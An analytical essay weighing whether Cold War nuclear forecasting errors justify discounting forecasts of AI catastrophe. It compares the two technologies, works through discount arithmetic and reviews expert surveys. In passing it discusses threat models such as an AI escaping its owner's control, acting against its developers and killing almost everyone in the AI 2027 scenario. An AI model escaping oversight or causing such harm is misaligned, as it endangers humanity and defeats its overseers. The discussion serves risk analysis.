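John Mueller now makes the same case about artificial intelligence (AI) that he has long made about nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026) opens with the claim that AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity in the next decade. Mueller replies that such "extravagant concerns are hardly new". He compares the claim with a British prime minister's warning, after the First World War, that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and with Grew's certainty of war with the Soviet Union and Morgenthau's forecast of a strategic nuclear war.

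Mueller calls Morgenthau "far from unusual", which is doubtful, since none of the expert groups surveyed between 1978 and 1985 said that nuclear war was likely. But Mueller's main point, which doesn't depend on Morgenthau, is that if clever and well-informed people were badly wrong about one new technology, perhaps they are wrong about the next one too.

### Who draws the inference

Several other writers reason similarly. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) begins with nuclear war and moves through pollution, overpopulation and global warming to AI. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. The libertarian magazine Reason (2023) repeats a mathematician's estimate that the odds were "about three to one against survival", and concludes that people should be skeptical of fears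 about AI. Recht's *The Doom Franchise* (2026) is equally scornful, but bases its argument on the 1970s computer models that predicted overpopulation and environmental collapse.

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist and a prominent sceptic about AI catastrophe, accepts only part of this argument. In an essay adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he described nuclear war as a real threat that was far from solved. He compared the fear of AI instead to the false alarm over the Y2K bug, which was supposed to make computers fail when the year 2000 began. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), he still calls most scenarios of AI doom "preposterous", though he accepts in the subtitle that AI has real dangers.

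Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In one of its endings, an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, reports that Alexander puts the chance of human extinction from AI between one in five and one in three.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, also distrust numerical forecasts of AI catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI closely enough to yield a probability. Their conclusion supports Mueller's distrust, but their reasoning also counts against his use of the Cold War as a precedent.

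In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in ten. He gave nuclear war one in a thousand, which is in the lower half of the estimates collected by the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasts. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional forecast stated without doubt, where "it" means an AI far more capable than people. In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, Greenberg (2025) interviewed Soares about whether this danger differs in kind from that of nuclear weapons, partly because developers grow AI systems through training rather than design them piece by piece.

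Written out in full, the argument for distrust has four steps:

1. Informed people overstated nuclear danger.
2. They did so through general habits: they read ability as intent, overlooked countermeasures and gained from sounding alarmed.
3. Forecasts of AI catastrophe come from the same habits.
4. People should therefore lower those forecasts.

### Which nuclear forecasts were too high

Informed people, including Kennedy, Beaton, and Lugar's experts, expected many more nuclear-armed states than there turned out to be. Those who were certain that nuclear war would come within a fixed time were also wrong.

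But most present forecasts of AI catastrophe are much less certain than Snow's or Morgenthau's. The 10% risk per decade that Mueller objects to is about 1% a year, which is also Hellman's estimate for nuclear war. Forty-two years of peace would be only about 1.5 times as likely if the annual risk were 0.1% as if it were 1%. Alexander's range of one in five to one in three is lower than the one-third to one-half chance that Americans in the early 1980s gave to a nuclear war in their lifetimes. The Cold War did not show that those Americans were wrong, so it gives little reason to think that Alexander is. There is more reason to doubt Yudkowsky and Soares, because their confidence is closer to Snow's.

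Mueller could answer that Lugar's experts were not certain either, and that they still expected four times too many new nuclear-armed states over ten years. This is a good answer for forecasts of how widely a technology will spread. But some of the leading sceptics about AI doom are among those who expect AI to spread fastest. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan write that adversaries can match the most advanced AI within months. If the nuclear record is a reason to doubt forecasts of rapid spread, it is also a reason to doubt their claim.

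### The habits behind the errors

In an article republished by the Cato Institute, Mueller wrote that the "grand mistake of the Cold War" was to infer "desperate intent from apparent capacity". The lists of candidate states support him, since Sweden, Japan and West Germany could all have built the bomb but did not. Pinker finds a similar mistake in fears of AI. He argues that people confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate because evolution gave humans both, and that an AI designed by people could be very intelligent without wanting to rule anyone.

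Forecasters also tend to assume that a danger will grow and that people won't respond to it. Pinker's example is the prediction that a natural resource will run out. As the most accessible supplies are used up, the price rises, so people use less, dig deeper or find a substitute, and the resource doesn't run out. Russell and Schell similarly left out the possibility that governments would learn to keep nuclear weapons without fighting a nuclear war.

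Pinker writes that commentators who spread fear may seem serious and responsible, while measured ones seem complacent. Some Cold War forecasters had more concrete rewards. The American bomber command, for instance, used alarming simulations to argue for more bombers.

These habits explain the errors less well than they seem to, because forecasters also erred in the other direction. American intelligence expected the first Soviet bomb several years too late and did not foresee India's 1998 tests. Mueller himself says that the mistake reversed after the September 11 attacks, when people inferred "desperate capacity from apparent intent". A theory that explains exaggerated intent in one decade and exaggerated capacity in another needs a way to predict which will come next. The proliferation specialists in Tetlock's study exaggerated less than the generalists, which is hard to explain if professional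 reward was the main cause.

The habits can also fade. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked several groups how many countries would have nuclear warheads at the end of 2024. The median answer in every group, including a sample of the public, was nine, which was correct. The question was easy because the deadline was only two years away, but Kennedy's four-year forecast had been wrong by a factor of two or more.

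It is reasonable to argue that alarmed forecasters often make these mistakes, so it is worth checking whether a given group has made them. But the fact that Cold War analysts made them doesn't show that today's AI researchers do.

### What forecasts of AI catastrophe rest on

There have been no AI catastrophes to count, so forecasters reason mainly from how quickly AI is improving, what a system much more capable than people might do, and how current systems behave.

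The evidence of rapid improvement is very strong. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) recalls that Pinker doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI would get much more intelligent than it was at the time, and that he was wrong each time. In the 2022 debate, critics cited examples such as a model's failure to add one trophy to two others. Four years later, an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the mathematics of fluids. Alexander accepts that progress will eventually level off, but he sees no good argument that it will stop just short of human ability.

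All this is evidence of ability, and Cold War forecasters also had plenty of evidence of that kind. They knew that Sweden could build a bomb, but had much worse evidence of what its government would do. Someone who moves directly from "AI will be able to kill everyone" to "AI probably will" repeats their mistake of inferring action from ability.

Evidence about how AI systems behave would be more useful, but people disagree about how to interpret it. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), for example, Kaplan discusses what recent incidents with rogue AI agents did and did not show.

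Pinker wrote that an AI could cause a catastrophe by single-mindedly pursuing a goal only if people were clever enough to build an all-powerful AI and foolish enough to put it in charge "without testing how it works". But harm could also happen during the tests. If developers tested a system's hacking skills and mistakenly left it connected to the internet, it could damage real computers by carrying out the task they gave it, even if it didn't seek power.

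An accident of that kind would do far less harm than a catastrophe. Whether such harm could grow to threaten humanity depends on how much more capable AI systems become and how well people contain them.

One finding from 2026 supports the sceptics. Many forecasts of explosive progress assume that AI will soon take over AI research and improve itself. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a test in which the best available AI agents carried out open-ended research and wrote papers, which expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected". The researchers see a growing gap between open-ended tasks and those where success is easy to verify, on which AI has improved very quickly. This is evidence against scenarios in which AI research runs itself within a year or so, but much weaker evidence about the 2030s. The researchers plan to repeat the test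 regularly as models improve.

The case that AI forecasters share the bad habits of Cold War forecasters rests mostly on who makes the AI forecasts. In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that people who believe this can easily imagine it ending badly. They write that a high estimate of doom has become a way to show commitment in the AI safety community. Many professional forecasters belong to the same circles, so they are not a neutral check. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball blames the companies and calls the destruction of humanity by AI a story that the industry imposed.

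These are good reasons for suspicion, but Ord is a counterexample. If he exaggerated technological dangers in general, we would expect him to exaggerate the risk of nuclear war too. He gave it a hundredth of the probability he gave to AI, so his view of AI must come from something more specific than general pessimism. The charge against the industry also has a weakness, because a company that calls its own product a threat to humanity invites governments to restrict it.

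Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a forecaster's track record can't reveal this kind of exaggeration. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, reliably identifying the better one takes on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the log score and about a trillion with the Brier score. If both answer the same questions, luck affects them equally and about 100,000 questions are enough, but no forecaster will ever answer that many.

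Narayanan and Kapoor also make a weaker argument about the log score. It penalizes a forecast that is too low much more harshly than one that is too high, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose the higher end of the plausible range. But if a forecaster thinks 10% and 0.1% are equally likely to be right, the correct forecast is their average, about 5%, so it isn't an exaggeration. They also decline to discuss why forecasters might underestimate the risk, which is a poor way to work out a probability. They decline because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict AI, which may be a fair rule for politics.

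### Nuclear weapons and AI as subjects for forecasting

Even if AI forecasters reason much as Cold War forecasters did, the same reasoning could be wrong about nuclear weapons but right about AI. The table compares the two technologies on the points that matter most for a forecast. The last column shows which way each difference should move a forecast of AI catastrophe that starts from the nuclear record.

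| | Nuclear weapons | AI | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence between states | An attacker can expect retaliation | Retaliation cannot deter an accident or an unidentified attacker | Up |
| Number of builders | Nine states after 81 years | Several companies, with rivals months behind | Up |
| Commercial incentives | Few civilian uses for a bomb | Enormous civilian uses | Mostly up |
| Scarce materials | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips, but the main techniques are public | Up |
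| Harm from the system itself | Accidents only | Systems may act against their developers' wishes | Up |
| Defence | Very little against a large attack | Defenders can use the same tools as attackers | Down |

One popular explanation of the nuclear peace is that leaders held back because they expected retaliation. Threats of retaliation are useless against the danger that an AI system escapes its owner's control. The owner would suffer with everyone else, so it has a strong reason to be cautious, but only if it believes in the danger. After August 1945 every government knew what an atomic bomb could do to a city. Nothing comparable has happened with AI, and companies and governments disagree about whether it could.

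The difference in materials is just as important. Kapoor and Narayanan write that controlling the bomb was "at least somewhat enforceable" because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to make and hard to replace. They think AI has no equivalent because its core techniques are well known. American export controls on chips may slow a rival, but they do little to keep dangerous capabilities out of reach while developers release models that anyone can download. Controls on AI could also fail after a single discovery that made training much cheaper, whereas nuclear controls did not need rebuilding every few years.

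AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* likewise argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, and that comparisons with the bomb lead people to expect too much from efforts to control the spread of AI. Many governments gave up the bomb because it was expensive, dangerous and not very useful to them, but few will give up AI for those reasons. Sweden's parliament might have decided differently if the country could have sold its bomb research to hospitals and banks. Some commercial incentives encourage safety, because customers want products that follow instructions. But a company racing its competitors may fix the faults its customers notice and neglect rarer, more dangerous ones.

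Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect a catastrophe, and they offer these arguments as reasons not to regulate AI as strictly as uranium. Yet if restraint and scarce materials helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states down to nine, and AI has less of both, then the nuclear record makes AI look safer than it is.

They answer that AI allows for better defences. After the internet arrived, computer worms caused billions of dollars of damage and fifteen-year-olds could bring down major websites. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, improving their browsers and operating systems, and installing fixes faster. Governments did not restrict computers in response. For years, automated tools have been far better than people at finding certain flaws, and defenders adopted them because they were freely available. A biological attack needs materials, equipment and practical skill as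 well as information, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA whether or not an AI helped the attacker.

No city ever had a defence like this against a hydrogen bomb, so the difference is a real reason to be more hopeful about AI. That reason is stronger when the threat is people misusing AI than when it is an AI system that finds flaws better than the defenders do. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly protected, and that the transition will probably not be smooth.

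Forecasters have much less evidence about AI than about nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the world has almost 80 years' experience of nuclear weapons, but its forecasters still argued about the base rate of nuclear catastrophe, and most often said it was zero. One team found that choosing different past cases could change the estimate tenfold or more. Even so, the forecasters disagreed less about nuclear risk than about AI risk.

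### Whether a bad record should lower a new forecast

In principle the last step of the argument is sound. If forecasts of a certain kind have usually been too high, it is sensible to expect another forecast of that kind to be too high as well, just as a doctor whose patients usually outlive their prognoses should start predicting longer survival.

It is hard to decide which past events count as the same kind. Narayanan and Kapoor look at events that people have compared with human extinction by AI, including the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. They conclude that none of these is evidence of whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. If they are right, the nuclear record can't show that an AI forecast is too high either. Their argument would leave the forecast without support, which is a different criticism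 from Mueller's.

Others think that imperfect comparisons with the past are better than none. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, tried several and got starting estimates for human extinction from AI by 2070 that ranged from one in 10,000 to one in six, so the estimate depends largely on the choice of comparison. A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replying to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, argues that probabilities make forecasters accountable. A forecast of 10% is at least easier to dispute than a warning of "serious danger".

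The lists of failed prophecies also include warnings that were at least partly right. CSIS counts a 2019 warning about the next pandemic among its panics, but a pandemic began that same year and killed millions. Mueller's first example is the prime minister who thought the next war would wipe out European civilisation. Armies hardly used chemical weapons in that war, and European civilisation recovered, but tens of millions of Europeans died. Dismissing that warning in 1930 because earlier prophecies of doom had failed would have been a terrible mistake. And no record of predictions of human extinction can include a correct one, because nobody would be alive to add it.

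If failed forecasts count against people who fear AI, they should also count against people who don't. According to Alexander, Pinker has a poor record of predicting AI progress. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some of their predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already proved false or soon will. These predictions were about what AI can do, so the sceptics could still be right that it won't destroy humanity. By the same reasoning, someone who was wrong about famine in the 1970s could still be right about the danger of AI.

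Even after these objections, the Cold War record gives some reason to lower forecasts of AI catastrophe. Cold War forecasters did confuse ability with intent, and some arguments about AI rest on the same mistake. People whose forecasts depend on it should lower them, but those who have relied on evidence about how AI systems behave and allowed for how people may respond have less reason to.

### The opposite lesson

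The nuclear record can also support more effort against AI risk, if the world avoided nuclear war and wide proliferation because governments worked hard to prevent them. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The UN Secretary-General proposed an AI agency modelled on the IAEA, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested one like the American regulator of nuclear power plants, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024).

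Trying to prevent proliferation took a lot of money and work. Kapoor and Narayanan list the IAEA, the NPT, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. These efforts probably stopped a few states, including Taiwan and South Korea. They mattered much less for the many governments that never wanted the bomb, and their effect on the chance of war is unknown. Mueller estimates that the United States spent $5 trillion to $10 trillion on its nuclear arsenal during the Cold War, and he considers most of it wasted. Someone who credits deterrence with keeping the peace would consider part of that spending necessary for safety.

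Y2K shows what kind of evidence could settle such a dispute. The world spent about a hundred billion dollars on reprogramming, and the people who did it claimed to have averted a disaster. But Pinker points out that the many countries and small businesses that had made no preparations had no problems either. They served as a control group, and their experience is good evidence that the danger had been small. There is no such group for nuclear war, because there was only one Cold War. There may be one for lesser harms from AI, since some companies take precautions that others skip, but there will be none for a catastrophe that affects everyone.

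Alarm about AI could itself also do damage, as Pinker thinks false alarms did in the arms race of the 1960s and the invasion of Iraq. *Today's AI Threat*, from the Stanford research centre CISAC, warns that treating AI like a nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary tool that people can control.

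People can accept the lesson about effort and still lower their forecasts if they expect governments and companies to make that effort and succeed. But they can't then use the lower forecast to argue that the effort is unnecessary.

### Between alarm and dismissal

In November 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani announced a non-profit to study how societies can adapt to advanced AI. Kapoor and colleagues chart views about AI on two axes. One is how seriously a person takes AI's power to transform society, and the other is how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and the time organisations take to change.

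People who see AI's power and ignore the obstacles expect superintelligence to overcome everything in its way. Kapoor and colleagues find this view among AI executives who promise a century of progress in a few years, and among some of the industry's strongest critics, who want to slow AI down for that reason. People who see only the obstacles want to protect existing jobs and institutions from AI. The missing group takes both the power and the obstacles seriously. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of new medicines. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. A sceptic might stop there, but they would ask whether trials could safely become faster.

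Applied to danger, this position avoids the worst mistakes of the Cold War forecasters. Snow and Beaton extended a trend and left out most of what might interrupt it. Mueller looks back at the interruptions and treats them as almost inevitable. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and to become widely available, and they think the outcome depends on defences people have yet to build. Alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend, is only one of these. They consider resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected.

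They do not give a probability of catastrophe, so nobody can score their position as a forecast of one. They do intend to measure things that are relevant to it, such as whether AI can carry out research by itself and how quickly its use spreads. This approach would have been good in 1960, when forecasters could have learned more by tracking which governments were trying to build a bomb than they did by counting reactors.

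The weakness of relying on resilience is that it takes time to build. Kapoor and Narayanan admit in their essay on government intervention that an attacker does not have to wait for institutions to adapt. They also admit that the American government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires, and they fear that it will turn to drastic measures if it fails at that work. Yudkowsky and Soares would need only one further assumption to reject the whole approach, that the first serious failure will leave nobody to learn from it. The Cold War offers little evidence on that assumption, because even a nuclear war would probably have left survivors who could learn from it.

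## How large a discount the record could support

If the Cold War record is a reason to lower forecasts of AI catastrophe, we still have to decide by how much. A natural measure is a correction factor, which is the share of forecast events that happened divided by the average probability forecasters gave them. If forecasters gave a set of events an average probability of 20% and 10% of the events happened, the factor is 0.5, and it makes sense to halve the next forecast of the same kind.

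The record gives no usable discount factor for nuclear war, because there is only one outcome to score. Specialists in 1997 put the chance of nuclear war within 25 years at 11% on average, and none occurred, so the factor is zero. It would also be zero if they had said 1% or 90%. Multiplying by zero would reduce every forecast of nuclear war to a 0% chance, which 25 years without one cannot justify.

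### The factor for proliferation

Proliferation forecasts cover many candidate countries, so a discount factor can be calculated for them. Tetlock and colleagues asked 42 questions about the next 25 years, and 12% of the events they asked about happened.

| Group | Average 25-year forecast | Share that came true | Correction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 16% | 12% | 0.75 |
| Generalists | 18% | 12% | 0.67 |

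This evidence supports cutting a specialist's forecast by a quarter and a generalist's by a third. Over ten years, neither group overestimated, so little or no discount is justified.

These factors depend heavily on a single outcome. If Iran had declared and tested a bomb by 2013, that would have counted in both rounds, and the answer to 17% of the questions would have been yes. The specialists' overestimate would have disappeared, along with most of the generalists'. Even with the actual outcomes, the 95% interval for the specialists' overestimate runs from zero to eight percentage points, which corresponds to a factor between 1 and 0.6.

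The averages and spreads in the study are also enough to calculate how a discount would have changed the forecasts' Brier scores. Cutting the specialists' 25-year forecasts by a quarter would have improved their score only from 0.052 to 0.049. Cutting the generalists' by a third would have improved theirs from 0.083 to 0.074. Dividing all the forecasts by three would have worsened the specialists' score to 0.072 and left the generalists' roughly unchanged. A flat discount lowers the forecasts for Pakistan and North Korea along with those for Sweden and Nigeria, so it weakens the correct warnings as well as the false alarms.

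Lugar's survey supports a larger discount. His experts' median forecasts were four times too high over ten years and six times too high over twenty, so the factors are a quarter and a sixth. These may be the more relevant factors because the experts' forecast was a single overall figure, like a forecast of AI catastrophe. But the factors come from one survey and depend on one country.

### A worked discount

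Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and a reader thinks such forecasts are equally likely to be accurate or three times too high. (The factor of three is between those from the two surveys.) The reader's own estimate should then be 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 3.3%, or about 6.7%.

If a forecast p has probability w of being too high by a factor of k, the discounted forecast is p × (1 − w + w/k). The table starts from a forecast of 10%.

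| Probability that the forecast is too high | If three times too high | If ten times too high | If a hundred times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8.3% | 7.8% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 6.7% | 5.5% | 5.1% |
| 75% | 5.0% | 3.3% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 4.0% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| 100% | 3.3% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

The discounted probability can never fall below p × (1 − w), however large the exaggeration. A reader who thinks there is one chance in four that the 10% is accurate must arrive at 2.5% or more. Getting below 1% takes more than 90% confidence that the forecast is too high by a factor of more than ten. Nothing in the proliferation surveys comes close to supporting that. Even if the reader were certain that the forecast was six times too high, as Lugar's experts were over twenty years, 1.7% would remain. If the catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, a 1.7% chance means about 14 million expected deaths.

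The example also leaves out the possibility that the forecast is too low. Suppose the reader gives a 40% chance that the forecast is three times too high, a 40% chance that it is accurate, and a 20% chance that the true figure is twice as high. The adjusted forecast is then 9.3%, which removes most of the discount.

The weights are guesses, and some researchers object to turning guesses into a single number. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a die that has a star on at least one side and possibly on as many as four. The chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six, and reporting only one of those numbers would hide how much is unknown. In the example above, this approach gives a range of 3.3% to 10% instead of 6.7%, and even the low end is not negligible. A range reflects the uncertainty in the weights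 more honestly, but it is harder to score afterwards.

Some forecasts have also been discounted already. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches 42% by direct reasoning and then lowers it to 17% to allow for being wrong. That cut is already larger than Tetlock's data support. The forecaster had previously used a method that cut the risk by more than a factor of ten, and now considers that method completely wrong. A reader who took another third off the 17% would partly be counting the same doubt twice.

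### Why near-certainty loses more

If the forecaster had said 99%, the same even odds would lower the forecast to 66%. That is a drop of 33 percentage points, compared with about three for the 10% forecast. Both forecasts fall by a third, but the cut to the 99% forecast raises the chance of avoiding the catastrophe from 1% to 34%.

A claim of near-certainty also deserves more doubt because a single failure is strong evidence against it. If people who say 99% are either accurate or right only half the time, one failed forecast favours the second possibility by 50 to 1. If people who say 10% are either accurate or three times too high, and the event doesn't happen, that favours the second possibility by only about 1.07 to 1. Snow's failed forecast is therefore a good reason to distrust people who are as sure as he was, but almost no reason to distrust people who say 10%.

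Among current forecasts, the discount matters most for Yudkowsky and Soares's. If the title of their book means a 95% risk, giving even odds that this is three times too high lowers it to 63%. That is a large cut, but 63% is still alarming. That figure applies only if somebody builds the kind of AI they describe, so a reader who thinks there is a one-in-two chance of that should put the overall risk from such AI at about 32%.

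### Current estimates of AI catastrophe

The best recent numbers come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists and people who work in the AI industry, so the panel is broader than the AI safety community.

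In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports their answers for two scenarios. The median expert put the chance at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if progress is slow and AI in 2030 is still just a capable assistant. The figures were 5% and 10% if progress is rapid and AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk of a catastrophe on this scale to AI.

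An earlier and much larger survey produced similar numbers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that in 2023 the median AI researcher gave about a 5% chance of human extinction or something like it. The median was similar across four wordings of the question, although one produced 10%.

Other surveys sound more alarming because they count smaller harms as catastrophes. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic within five years. But any loss above $100 billion qualified. A bad computer failure could cost that much without killing anyone, so these figures can't be compared with LEAP's.

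### How far the groups disagree

Averages of this kind hide a very large disagreement. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters debated threats to humanity for four months. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. Both sides had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither persuaded the other much.

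Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried again in 2023 with 22 people chosen because they disagreed, and reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (a version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025). Eleven were worried about AI, and eleven, most of them superforecasters, were sceptical. Over eight weeks the median sceptic put in 80 hours of work and the median worried participant 31. The participants forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to politicians and the public paying more attention to AI risk, which was a change outside the study.

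The table applies the proliferation factors, and a harsher division by three, to these estimates.

| Group | Event | Stated | Cut by a quarter | Cut by a third | Divided by three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow progress | AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 10% | 7.5% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
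| AI researchers in 2023 | Extinction or something like it | 5% | 3.8% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, worried group | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 15% | 13% | 6.7% |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, sceptics | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 0.09% | 0.08% | 0.04% |

Nuclear experts in the 2022 tournament gave an 8% chance of a nuclear catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, and superforecasters gave 4%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The LEAP experts' figure for rapid progress would still fall between those two estimates if it were cut by a third.

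These discounts may be too small for forecasts that run to 2100. On average, the forecasts in Tetlock's study were accurate over ten years but too high over 25, so the bias could keep growing over longer periods. The data include no 75-year forecasts to test this.

But the size of the discount matters much less than which group the reader believes. The worried group's forecast of 20% is about 170 times the sceptics' 0.12%, and dividing only the worried group's forecast by three leaves it more than 50 times as high. A reader who trusts the two groups equally would average their forecasts to about 10%, and that figure depends almost entirely on the weight given to the worried group.

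The nuclear record doesn't settle whom to trust on AI. In Tetlock's proliferation study, the specialists were more accurate than the generalists and also gave lower probabilities, which could be a reason to trust either specialists or the less alarmed group. On AI those are different groups, because the specialists give higher probabilities than the superforecasters.

Karger and colleagues have some evidence for discounting the most worried people in particular. Those people gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. The researchers think this fits people who look for evidence that confirms their views when an outcome is unlikely to embarrass them. That suspicion is fair, but the same pattern would appear if these people sincerely believed that AI is fairly safe now and will become dangerous when it is much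 more capable.

Some of the disagreement is about dates. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and included less extreme outcomes, such as a collapse in human well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. The sceptics expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the worried group in 2045. If the worried group is wrong mainly about timing, as American analysts were about India's bomb, its forecast for 2100 should be lower, but much of the danger would remain after that date.

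### The record of AI forecasts

The recent record of AI forecasts points in the opposite direction from the Cold War record. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 of 172 questions from 2022 that now have answers. Four were about AI milestones. Three of these concerned language models' scores on standard tests, and the fourth concerned when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI reached that level in July 2025.

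| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected progress to come later than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1. The evidence is much weaker than that because the outcomes aren't independent, since language models generally improved faster than expected.

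The error was specific to AI. The same people were too optimistic about green technology. They expected machines to capture at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

The LEAP experts also gave a low probability to a milestone that AI soon reached. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The experts gave this a 20% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to a summary by Bazir. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a quarter of them gave about 81% by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof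 of one of the listed problems, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The experts' 20% forecast for 2030 therefore has a Brier score of (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. If they thought a solution was equally likely in every year, they gave only about a 5% chance of one this early.

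Older AI forecasts often erred in the opposite direction, by predicting advances too early. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a tendency, based on limited data, for forecasters to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they make the forecast. Forecasts like this from the 1970s were much too early. The record as a whole therefore gives reason to doubt that forecasters know when AI will reach a given level, but only the recent part gives reason to expect that level sooner than they predict.

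### Errors about ability and errors about catastrophe

People who underestimated AI's abilities did not necessarily underestimate its danger. The Forecasting Research Institute found that every correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risks was close to zero. Experts and superforecasters were also about equally accurate overall, so the scores so far can't show which group is right about catastrophe.

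A capable AI would cause a catastrophe only if it did something terrible or helped someone else do it, and people failed to stop it. An analyst could likewise have misjudged how soon Sweden would be able to build a bomb and still have correctly predicted that it would not build one. Rosenberg's two groups agreed that AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, with the sceptics giving this a 90% chance and the worried group 88%. Their probabilities of catastrophe still differed by a factor of about 170.

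Errors about ability matter indirectly, because most forecasters think faster progress is more dangerous. The LEAP experts put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. A reader who gives rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress a 75% chance would put the risk at 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%. If the surprises of the past few years persuade the reader to raise the chance of rapid progress to 50%, the risk rises to 6%. Taking a third off for the proliferation record brings it back to 4%.

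The two corrections are similar in size, although they cancel exactly only because of the numbers in this example. Someone who applies the Cold War discount but ignores the record of AI forecasts is using only the evidence that lowers the estimated risk.
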